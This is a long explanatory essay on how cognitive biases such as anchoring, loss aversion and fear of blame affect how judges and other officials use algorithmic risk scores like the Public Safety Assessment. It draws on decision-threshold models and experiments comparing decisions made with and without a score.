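# Cognitive biases in how people read algorithmic risk scores, and what they mean for human oversight

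## Risk scores and the people who decide with them

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates how likely a specified bad outcome is in one case. American courts consult such scores when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Hospitals use them to decide who needs intensive care, and child-protection agencies use them to decide which reports of neglect warrant a visit. The score rarely settles the matter, because a judge, doctor or caseworker weighs it with everything else before deciding. Many agencies, and some laws, rely on that person for human oversight, which is the responsibility for noticing and correcting a system's errors.

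Whether human oversight works depends on how people read the risk score. Psychologists have found that wording, vivid stories and the fear of a loss skew how people handle probabilities. Judges and caseworkers may well have the same biases. The question is how these biases affect their decisions about a person's liberty or child when they are given a risk score.

### From past records to a score

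To build a risk score, a developer starts with old cases, looks for recorded facts that were associated with the bad outcome, and gives each fact a weight. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the most widely used pretrial instrument in the United States, is a simple example. Hundreds of localities in at least 26 states have adopted it, according to *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025). The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures created the PSA in 2013 from 1.5 million cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that supports courts using the instrument, reports that only about half of those cases were usable, because in the rest the defendants had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete.

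Nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released, so developers of pretrial risk scores see outcomes only for people whom earlier judges thought safe enough to release. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe this as the selective labels problem. Applying a score to everyone else is therefore an extrapolation.

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and past dealings with the courts. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and were rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Court staff add up the points and convert the total to a score from 1 to 6. The reader therefore sees a category, such as "3", without the rate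 of new arrests behind it.

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about ten in every hundred people with an estimate of 10% should go on to have the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. This matters because a judge who takes a percentage at face value is relying on the score being calibrated.

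### One bail case

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for a nonviolent felony while an earlier charge against him is still open. He has no convictions and has never missed a court date. Staff fill in the PSA from administrative records alone. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) bars them from using anything he tells them, such as that he has a new job or a sick mother. Under the points tables in the same organization's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), his age adds nothing and the open charge adds three points on the new-arrest scale, for a score of 3 out of 6. The open charge adds one point on the scale for missing court, for a score of 2. He is well short of the four points that trigger a separate warning flag for violence.

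Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, analysed 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. Of the 2,158 people with a new-arrest score of 3, 79.7% had no new arrest or charge during the pretrial period, so about 20% did. That 20% is a rate for the whole group, and people in the group can differ in age and criminal record. A 21-year-old with one misdemeanor conviction scores 3, and so does a 50-year-old whose only conviction, for a misdemeanor, led to a jail sentence. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, their validation of the PSA for Multnomah County, Oregon, say that the tool gives no actual probability for a single person.

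The same score can also correspond to different arrest rates in different places. In Pennington County, South Dakota, Zottola and colleagues found that about 31% of released defendants with a score of 3 had a new arrest, compared with 20% in the New Mexico study. Part of the gap may come from the samples, since the New Mexico study covered only felonies and more than half of the South Dakota cases were misdemeanors.

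Everyday language about probability can also be ambiguous. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues list five things that "a 20 percent chance of rain" could mean, including rain on 20 of 100 similar days and light rain that is certain to fall. A judge reads a score in the second way if they take "20%" to mean how dangerous the defendant is. The New Mexico figure counts any new arrest or charge, however minor, and 94% of defendants in the whole sample had no new arrest or charge for a violent offense.

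The system next applies a policy rule to the score to produce a recommendation, which is a suggested action such as detain, release or investigate. Each jurisdiction writes its own rule. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula combines the PSA scores with local resources and local tolerance for misbehavior to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. In Multnomah County, a grid turns the two scores into a level of monitoring, from none to weekly phone calls, and judges do not use the scores to choose between jail and release. A recommendation therefore combines a statistical prediction with someone's view of how much risk is acceptable. People easily confuse the prediction with the recommendation. As Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score*, a score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, yet readers often take a high one as advice to intervene.

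Then the file reaches the judge, who usually also has the arresting officer's report, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's ties to the community and the lawyers' arguments. Some of this is information that the score lacks, but some is noise, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give demeanor and the judge's own fatigue as examples. The judge's perceived risk is the probability the decision-maker believes after seeing the case and any score. It may be 10% or 40%, whatever the score implies. The judge can also override the recommendation, meaning make a different decision. In Dane County, judges who were given the recommendation overrode it in about a quarter of cases, based on counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues.

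### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). For new arrests, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In New Mexico, the PSA reached 0.713 for missed court dates and 0.678 for new arrests, but only 0.584 for its violence flag. Zottola and colleagues call values between 0.64 and 0.70 "good", while Severson and colleagues call them "fair".

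AUC and calibration measure different things. A tool that gave every defendant the overall average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart, with an AUC of 0.5. Another tool could rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk by half.

Research also often covers COMPAS and child-protection screening scores. COMPAS is a commercial tool for criminal courts. Its maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a simple weighted sum. Child-protection screening scores estimate from agency records how likely a child is to come to harm or enter foster care, and staff see them while deciding whether to investigate a report. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review that reports AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. For sentencing tools, the range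 was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. These figures come from criminal justice and do not apply to child protection.

Scores of this quality are useful for sorting people but still leave a lot of error. In New Mexico, about 60% of people with the highest new-arrest score, 6, had no new arrest.

### Why a probability does not settle the decision

Suppose the judge in the bail case settles on a perceived risk of 20%. The judge must still decide whether to jail or release the defendant, and either decision can be wrong. Jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble is a false positive, and releasing someone who goes on to do harm is a false negative.

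Call the cost of a needless detention c1, the cost of a missed harm c2, and the perceived risk p. Detention turns out needless with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. Release ends in harm with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c2. Detention is the cheaper choice when

p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1, which rearranges to p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the perceived risk above which a person chooses the cautious action. The threshold is 50% if a missed harm and a needless detention are equally bad, 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, if the missed harm is four times as bad, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

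If a rule jailed everyone in the New Mexico data with a new-arrest score of 4 or more, lowering the cut-off to 3 would jail another 2,158 people, of whom roughly 440 had a new arrest and 1,720 did not. That is a little under four needless detentions for each arrest avoided, so the lower cut-off is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a missed arrest is at least about four times as bad as a needless detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi seem right to call the choice of a cut-off normative rather than empirical.

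The formula simplifies, partly by treating a justified detention as harmless. If jail does harm c1 whether or not the defendant would have offended, the threshold in the 1-and-4 example rises from 20% to 25%. Imai and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that a risk score predicts what would happen without an intervention but not what the intervention would change. Cash bail might prevent a new arrest for one defendant, make no difference to another and push a third towards crime. If an intervention always does harm c1 and prevents only half of the harm from a new offence, the threshold in the same example is 50%. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive bail policy from scores.

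### Two ways a score can act

A score can change either side of this comparison. It can change perceived risk, as when a judge who would have guessed 40% settles on 25% after seeing the score. It can also move the threshold by changing how much weight people give risk against liberty, need or fairness. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) treat these as two stages, in which people first predict risk and then make a decision by balancing it against other goals.

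Risk scores are usually meant to change only what officials believe about a defendant's risk. Advocates argue that officials who keep their discretion will make better decisions with better predictions, while their values stay the same. Green and Chen doubt that this is safe to assume, because a risk assessment emphasizes one bad outcome and may make it more salient. The file contains a number for the chance of a new arrest, but typically none for the chance that the defendant will lose his job if jailed. More than 100 civil rights and social justice organizations have warned that this emphasis will lead judges to treat defendants more harshly.

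A change in how judges weigh errors can greatly increase detention even if their risk estimates stay the same. Suppose judges used to treat a missed harm as four times as bad as a needless detention, and seeing scores leads them to treat it as nine times as bad. The threshold for detention falls from 20% to 10%. In New Mexico, about 12% of people with a new-arrest score of 2 had a new arrest, so that whole group, the largest of the six, would now be above the threshold. Detention would rise without any legislature voting for the change, even if every risk estimate were accurate.

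Researchers cannot separate the two effects just by comparing decisions made with and without a score, because either effect could explain a rise in detention. They also have to ask people what they think the risk is.

### Habits of judgment that distort the reading

Four well-studied habits mainly affect perceived risk. One is *anchoring*, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it. A buyer shown an asking price of $400,000 will tend to value the same house more highly than one shown $300,000.

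*Base-rate neglect* means giving too little weight to how common an outcome is among similar cases. For example, someone who tests positive for a very rare disease often assumes they have it, although most positive results for such a disease may be false.

*Narrative reasoning* means judging a case by whether its details form a coherent story rather than by how often similar cases turn out badly. A passenger who notices fog, a late departure and a nervous-looking pilot may start to expect a crash, even though such flights almost always land safely.

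*Automation bias* means following automated advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, a driver might follow satellite navigation directions past a sign saying the road is closed.

A *framing effect* occurs when describing the same facts in different words or formats changes people's choices. The description can change what people believe about the facts or how much weight they give them. For example, shoppers tend to prefer beef labeled "75% lean" to the same beef labeled "25% fat".

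*Loss aversion* means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People judge whether a result is a gain or a loss by comparing it with another outcome, called the reference point. Someone who finds $50 in the street and loses it an hour later may go home annoyed, though no poorer than that morning. In a courtroom, the recommendation itself might become the reference point, a possibility economists have modeled formally.

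## Theory: when a recommendation becomes a reference point

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built the formal model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. They considered a judge who thinks a defendant is fairly safe but hesitates to release him because the system recommended jail. In their model, a recommendation gives the judge information about the defendant and also makes some mistakes feel worse than others.

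### The parts of prospect theory that matter

The second effect rests on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In a common version, gains and losses are measured from a reference point. A gain of size x has the value x^a, and a loss of size x has the value −λ × x^a.

The factor λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 1, gains and losses of the same size cancel out. At λ = 2, losing $100 hurts twice as much as winning $100 pleases. Loss aversion would explain why people turn down bets that favor them. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) gives the example of an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15, which often feels like a bad deal although it earns $2.50 on average. With λ = 2, and a = 1 for simplicity, the $15 loss counts as $30 and outweighs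 the $20 gain.

The exponent a is usually below 1, so each further dollar matters less than the one before, an effect called diminishing sensitivity. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, and the averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. At 0.67, doubling a gain raises its value by only about 59%.

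McLaughlin and Spiess use the reference point and λ, and leave diminishing sensitivity out.

### The model, step by step

A designer builds a system and a judge makes the decisions. The judge can take a safe action (jail) or a risky one (release). If released, the defendant would either stay out of trouble or do harm. Both the judge and the system have the defendant's record. The judge also hears the defendant answer questions in court, and the system draws on patterns in a large database of past cases. The reason for combining them is that each has some information the other lacks.

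The system reduces its information to one of two recommendations, detain or release. The judge sees the recommendation, forms a perceived risk p, and decides.

For the public, a needless detention is a loss of c1 and a missed harm is a loss of c2, as in the bail case above. The judge feels these losses too, plus an extra loss for any mistake made against the recommendation. If the judge releases someone the system recommended detaining and harm follows, the judge's loss is c2 + Δ2. If the judge detains someone the system recommended releasing, and that person would have been harmless, the loss is c1 + Δ1. An override that turns out well adds no loss.

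Suppose the system recommends detention. Detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c1, and releasing has an expected cost of p × (c2 + Δ2). The judge detains when

p > c1 / (c1 + c2 + Δ2).

If the system recommends release, releasing costs p × c2 and detaining costs (1 − p) × (c1 + Δ1). The judge detains when

p > (c1 + Δ1) / (c1 + Δ1 + c2).

Without advice, the decision threshold is c1 / (c1 + c2). A recommendation to detain lowers it and a recommendation to release raises it.

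Loss aversion determines the size of the extra costs. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge's reference point is the result of following the recommendation, and that anything worse counts λ times over. The extra costs are then Δ1 = (λ − 1) × c1 and Δ2 = (λ − 1) × c2.

### A worked example

Suppose a needless detention counts as a loss of 1, a missed harm counts as a loss of 4, and λ is 2. With no recommendation, the threshold is 20%, as before.

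Now the system recommends detention. Detaining gives the reference result, so it counts as zero, and releasing becomes a gamble. If the defendant stays out of trouble, the judge gains 1 by avoiding a needless detention. If the defendant does harm, the judge has a loss of 4 that feels like 8. Release is attractive only when (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 8, which requires the perceived risk p to be below 1/9, or about 11%.

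If the system recommends release, release counts as zero and detention is the gamble. Detention might prevent a harm, a gain of 4, or jail a harmless person, a loss of 1 that feels like 2. If the perceived risk is p, detention is attractive when 4p is greater than 2 × (1 − p), that is, when p is above 1/3.

| Advice | Threshold for detention | Defendant at 15% | Defendant at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
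| None | 20% | Release | Detain |
| Detain | 11% | Detain | Detain |
| Release | 33% | Release | Release |

The recommendation determines the outcome in both cases. The judge thinks the first defendant has a 15% chance of doing harm whichever recommendation is on the file, but jails him under one and frees him under the other. In a real court, the recommendation would probably change the judge's estimate too. The example holds the estimate fixed to isolate the recommendation's direct effect on the decision.

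The range from 11% to 33% could cover many people. It includes the new-arrest rates of the New Mexico defendants with scores of 2 and 3, so a judge whose estimates of risk matched those rates would follow the recommendation for both groups.

The model can also apply when the system gives only a score. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, a doctor reads a high risk score as advice to order a test, and the same penalties follow as if the system had recommended the test. The extra penalty might also grow with the score, so that a missed diagnosis feels worse after a score of 90% than after one of 60%.

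### Why this wastes what the judge knows

Detaining the defendant with a 15% risk has an expected loss to the public of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for releasing him. Releasing the defendant with a 30% risk has an expected loss of 1.20, compared with 0.70 for detaining him. In both cases the judge counted the recommendation twice, first in estimating the risk and again in making the decision, so what the judge had learned in the courtroom no longer affected the outcome.

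McLaughlin and Spiess prove that stronger loss aversion of this kind can never reduce the public's expected loss and may raise it. As the extra losses grow without limit, the judge overrides the recommendation only when certain. The harm is greatest in noisy cases, where some chance of error remains whatever the judge does, and it disappears when the judge is sure of the answer.

How much this matters depends on how informative the system's evidence is. In one of their examples, the judge's evidence and the system's evidence are each a number between 0 and 1, independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The defendant does harm exactly when the two add up to at least 1, and the system recommends detention when its own number is above one half. With errors weighted as above, a judge working alone makes mistakes equivalent to 40 needless detentions per 100 defendants. The recommendation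 reduces this to 20 for a judge with no loss aversion and to 21.6 for one with λ = 2, so loss aversion removes only 8% of the benefit.

That result depends on the system having as much information as the judge. A recommendation that adds no information would still move the threshold, so it could only do harm. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none, and argue that systems should sometimes withhold advice.

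They also assume that the judge and the public agree on c1 and c2. If they disagree, leaning on the recommendation might help. For example, a judge might treat a missed harm as nine times as bad as a needless detention, while the public treats it as four times as bad. Without a recommendation, this judge detains when the risk is above 10%. With λ = 2, a recommendation to release raises that threshold to about 18%, close to the 20% the public would want. But a recommendation to detain lowers it to about 5%, making the judge even harsher.

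### Fear of blame gives the same thresholds

A judge with no loss aversion might behave the same way out of fear of an audit or a hostile newspaper story. Suppose a release that goes wrong means a loss of 4 for the judge, and a reprimand for overriding the system adds another 4. The threshold under a recommendation to detain is then 1/(1 + 4 + 4), which is 11% again. Suppose also that a recommendation to release protects the judge from some of the blame, so that a release that goes wrong means a loss of only 2. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Someone who sees only the judge's decisions cannot tell this judge from the loss-averse one.

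The economist Alex Albright has suggested that this kind of cover explains some bail decisions in Kentucky. The fear can also make people more cautious. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI evaluation that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability.

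Decisions can help distinguish loss aversion from fear of blame. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish risky overrides more than cautious ones. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued, and nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Fear of blame alone might therefore lower the threshold under advice to detain and leave the threshold under advice to release at 20%, whereas loss aversion with a single λ must move both. A change in only the first threshold would count against loss aversion. Fear of blame could still explain a change in both, because its penalties for the two kinds of override can vary independently.

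Judges may also avoid overriding a recommendation because it is a nuisance, for example if they have to write a justification every time. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a cost d that applies to every override, right or wrong. With error costs of 1 and 4, a d of 0.45 also gives a threshold of about 11% under advice to detain. If d is above 1, the judge would jail even a defendant who was certain to be harmless. A judge who fears only mistakes would release that defendant, so cases with an obvious answer could distinguish the two explanations.

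The difference matters because a chief judge can change the audit rules or shorten the form, but neither change would make judges less loss-averse.

### How large and how general loss aversion is

The worked example uses λ = 2 because it is a round number and close to the best available average. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

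Other estimates differ a good deal. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this mean with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 and with two smaller meta-analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt analyzed 33 studies of how consumers choose brands and estimated 1.49 with their basic model and 1.73 with a fuller one. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries with both gains and losses. The table applies these values to the bail example.

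| Source of the estimate | λ | Threshold if advised to detain | Threshold if advised to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 lottery studies | 1.31 | 16% | 25% |
| 33 brand-choice studies, basic model | 1.49 | 14% | 27% |
| 607 estimates from many fields | 1.955 | 11% | 33% |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 2.25 | 10% | 36% |

With the lowest value, the judge in the two cases above would release the defendant at 15% and detain the one at 30%, whatever the system recommended.

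Researchers also disagree about whether loss aversion is general. Kahneman thought it was probably the most useful contribution he and Tversky had made to the study of decisions. In 2020, Mrkva and colleagues defended it against critics and reported finding it even for small losses. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, got the same result with the original tasks. But in those tasks gains and losses differed in size, the losses came in increasing order, and status quo effects could influence the choice. Zeif and Yechiam also reran the tasks without these features. In five studies with 2,001 people, where gains and losses were symmetrical and in random order, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

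It is unclear which side of this dispute applies to bail decisions. The possible harm is large, but it falls mostly on people other than the judge, whereas lottery players lose their own money. An average λ estimated from lotteries and shopping is at best a rough guide to how a judge weighs injury to a stranger.

The biggest gap in the argument is probably the choice of reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the recommendation sets it. They cite studies that fit this assumption, such as experiments in which people stick more closely to advice they see before forming their own view, but anchoring could also produce that result. A judge's reference point might instead be release, as the normal outcome, or what they usually do in such cases. If it were always release, a judge with λ = 2 would have a threshold of 33% whatever the system recommended, and the recommendation could affect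 the decision only through the judge's beliefs.

### Whether people blame those who override

Researchers have tested the blame explanation more directly by asking people to judge officials and doctors after something has gone wrong. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the clearest support, a medical malpractice experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two invented suits, one over a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other over a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died.

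In the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the description. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the extra costs in the model. Suppose a missed finding normally costs a radiologist four times as much as a false alarm, and that this cost rises and falls with the chance of losing in court. The threshold for caution would then drop from 20% to about 16% after the AI flags a problem, and rise to about 22% after it finds nothing. That is a real shift, but much smaller than the one from 11% to 33%. The estimate also suggests that disagreeing with the AI increases a radiologist's legal risk more than agreeing with it reduces that risk.

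The penalty depends on what jurors know and on how the radiologist worked. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third. In a 2026 follow-up, the same team gave nearly 300 mock jurors a case in which the AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag; in the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it (AJMC, 2026). Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that perceived liability fell when the AI was properly integrated into the workflow. Because the penalty changes with how the radiologist read the scan, it looks more like a judgment about diligence than a fixed penalty for overriding the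 AI.

The evidence on judges goes against the blame explanation, which predicts that following an algorithm reduces blame and overriding it increases blame. Ozer and colleagues described a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge either decided alone or followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The study pooled two American samples, with 923 and 1,842 usable respondents.

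Blame rose slightly whether the judge had followed the algorithm (by about 9%) or overridden it (by about 6%). The two increases were not distinguishable from each other, and neither made people less willing to vote for the judge. In a third sample, there was no significant difference on average. Some respondents thought a judge who agreed with the algorithm had given up the duty to decide, and they blamed the judge more for that. People who generally trust experts blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm.

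The two experiments may differ because a brain bleed is already visible on the scan when the radiologist reads it, whereas a judge who overrides a forecast has only taken a risk that turned out badly. If so, we can infer little about bail from the radiology result. However, the survey does not show that judges do not fear blame. They act on the blame they expect, which may be more than the public would assign.

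### The opposite prediction: people reject good algorithms

McLaughlin and Spiess predict that people will defer too much to algorithms, but many studies have found that people defer too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) named this tendency algorithm aversion. In their five studies, some participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, and then everyone chose whether to stake their bonus on the algorithm or a human. Those who had watched the algorithm, and seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

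Diminishing sensitivity is one explanation for why people choose a human over an algorithm with a smaller average error. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) applied it to forecasting errors, with a perfect answer as the reference point. The difference between being off by 0 and being off by 2 feels much larger than the difference between 10 and 12. Suppose the annoyance of an error is its square root. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then causes an annoyance of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 9 otherwise causes an average annoyance of only 1.5, so someone with these preferences picks the human even though the human's average error is 4.5.

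In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people used the best possible algorithm less as the task became more unpredictable. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* adds that people did so even when they knew the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecast had a better chance of being perfect.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested the mechanism. Participants spent 20 rounds predicting a number from three inputs, saw a model's predictions alongside their own, and then chose which would determine their bonus. For half of them, the model was always off by 1. For the rest, it was right half the time and off by 2 half the time. Both versions had the same average error and the same expected bonus, and only 11 of the 501 participants did better than the model in the practice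 rounds. Yet 36% chose the model when it was always slightly wrong, compared with 51% when it was sometimes perfect. People do not care only about perfection, though. In another of his studies, 92% preferred a model that was always off by 1 to one that was perfect twice in ten tries and badly wrong the other eight times.

These participants predicted quantities, so applying the result to risk scores takes an extra step. A score of 20% can never be exactly right about one defendant, who either does harm or does not. If the score is calibrated, a judge who predicts that each defendant with that score will do no harm is exactly right four times out of five. Someone who mostly values being exactly right may therefore see even a good probability as a forecast that is never exactly right.

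Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, argue that no single cause explains algorithm aversion. They list a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort with letting a machine judge people, a belief that experts know things an algorithm cannot, ignorance of why algorithms work, and a greater readiness to forgive human errors than algorithmic ones. Several of these seem likely in a courtroom. They give bail as an example of a decision that people may think a human should make, and note that experienced professionals are often reluctant to defer to algorithms.

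Sunstein and Gaffe also give loss aversion a different role than McLaughlin and Spiess do. They describe a bond trader who follows an algorithm when it projects gains but trusts his own judgment when it projects losses. The trader's reference point is his current position, so loss aversion makes him reject the advice. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the reference point is the advice, so loss aversion makes the judge follow it. Loss aversion alone therefore does not predict whether people will defer to an algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe also think that people who want to pass on blame may welcome an algorithm, and that a junior employee may welcome one because following it seems safer for their career.

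Algorithm aversion and excessive deference can occur in the same decision. Suppose a judge puts a defendant's risk at 15%, and the system estimates 40% and recommends detention. The judge distrusts the system's estimate and stays at 15%. If the judge is still reluctant to override the recommendation, with λ = 2, the threshold for detention has dropped to 11%, so the judge detains the defendant anyway. The court's records would show only that the judge followed the recommendation. Someone would have to ask how high the judge thought the risk was to find out that the judge didn't believe the system's estimate.

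## Experiments that compare decisions with and without a score

In the simplest experiments on risk scores, researchers give some people a case file and others the same file with a score, then compare their decisions. In 2021, Green and Chen also asked participants to estimate the risk, so they could distinguish changes in perceived risk from changes in how much weight people gave that risk in their decisions.

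### Separating belief from weight

Green and Chen recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 2,140 who passed checks of attention and understanding. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. These loans are meant to help people with low incomes, so caution has a downside in both settings.

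Participants read short profiles of real defendants and borrowers. Half also saw a risk score that Green and Chen had built from past cases. Its AUCs were 0.67 for pretrial violations (a new arrest or a missed court date) and 0.69 for loan defaults, similar to those of tools in use. The score appeared as a percentage, in steps of ten, with no recommendation.

Three-quarters of the participants made decisions about 30 people each, and the other quarter estimated the risk for 40 people each. Nobody did both, because asking people for a risk estimate would make them think about risk even if they saw no score. Green and Chen therefore used the average estimate of about 18 other participants as the perceived risk behind each decision. These participants had assessed the same defendant and, like the decision-maker, had either all seen the score or all not seen it.

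They then fitted this equation, where q is the chance of detention:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × (perceived risk × score shown).

"Score shown" is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the rest. If the score changes only beliefs about risk, c and d are zero, and a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% has the same chance of detention with or without it. A positive c means participants who see the score are more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and a positive d means their likelihood of choosing detention rises faster as perceived risk rises.

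### What the score changed

The score improved predictions. Green and Chen graded each estimate as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if not, so a perfect forecaster averages 1. The average grade rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loans. Without the score, participants' estimates of the chance of default averaged 38.5%, although only 15.3% of these borrowers had defaulted. With the score, their estimates averaged 24.3%.

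The score also changed what people did at a given level of perceived risk, as the fitted rates show.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

In the pretrial setting, participants who saw the score were more sensitive to risk. They detained fewer people whose perceived risk was below about 42% and more people whose perceived risk was above it. In the loan setting, participants who saw the score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk.

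The perceived risk at which half of participants choose the cautious action gives a rough average decision threshold. For detention, the threshold was about 46% without a score and 45% with one. For loans, it fell from about 69% to 53%. The formula for the threshold, c1 / (c1 + c2), implies that participants without a score treated a default as a little under half as bad as a needless rejection. Participants with a score treated the two as almost equally bad, so the relative weight of a default roughly doubled.

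Participants did not seem to notice the score's effect on their decisions. When asked afterwards how officials should divide 100 points among goals such as freedom and preventing crime, those who had seen the score and those who had not gave similar answers. Those who had seen it even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

### Where the 1.9% and 8.3% come from

Green and Chen's two main results come from simulations, in which the score increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points and reduced government aid by 8.3 percentage points.

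Green and Chen fitted models of how participants estimated risk and how they turned those estimates into decisions, with and without the score. They applied these models to 4,375 defendants and 4,231 borrowers whom the participants had not seen, drawn from the same records. To isolate the change in the weight people gave to risk, they compared two simulations in which people estimated risk with the score. In the first, people then made decisions as participants without a score did, a combination that never occurred in the experiment. In the second, they made decisions as participants with a score did.

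For loans, the simulated rejection rate with the score was 14.9% under the old way of deciding and 23.2% under the new one, a difference of 8.3 points. Without the score it was 22.2%, so introducing the score raised the rejection rate by only about one point. The 8.3 points are the increase over the rate expected if the score had improved predictions and changed nothing else.

The gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates grew by 1.9 points, from 5.6 under the old way of deciding to 7.5 under the new one. Detention fell by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 for white defendants. Black defendants had a higher average perceived risk, so they gained less from the greater leniency towards low-risk people. The gap also grew in participants' actual decisions. Green and Chen report that it rose from 8.8 to 10.4 points, but the detention rates they give for each race imply a smaller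 rise, from 9.0 to 9.6.

### Two doubts about the separation

Using other people's average estimates to measure perceived risk could be enough to produce the pretrial pattern. Suppose everyone detains above a perceived risk of 50%, and individual estimates for one defendant average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points. About 31% of people would detain him. If seeing the same score narrows the standard deviation to 10 points, only 16% would, although nobody's threshold has changed. For a defendant with an average of 60%, the share would rise from 69% to 84%. The standard deviation in the experiment was about 22 points, so seeing the same score could have narrowed it.

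This cannot explain the loan result, because less disagreement would have reduced rejections for low-risk applicants. The loan result may instead reflect how participants were paid. Green and Chen paid the estimators a bonus for accuracy and the decision-makers a flat fee, so the estimators had more reason to follow the score. Rejections stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it, as they would have if the decision-makers had ignored it.

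Green and Chen answer that rejections rose for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell, and that a score is unlikely to push estimators and decision-makers in opposite directions. This answer is weak, because if decision-makers ignored the score, rejections would still rise by chance for about half of the applicants. Their more persuasive result is that, across applicants, rejection rates changed by 0.42 points for each point of change in perceived risk, so decision-makers did respond to the score. At that rate, the average fall of 14 points in perceived risk should have cut the rejection rate by about 6 points. It rose by 1 point instead, which suggests that people gave risk more weight.

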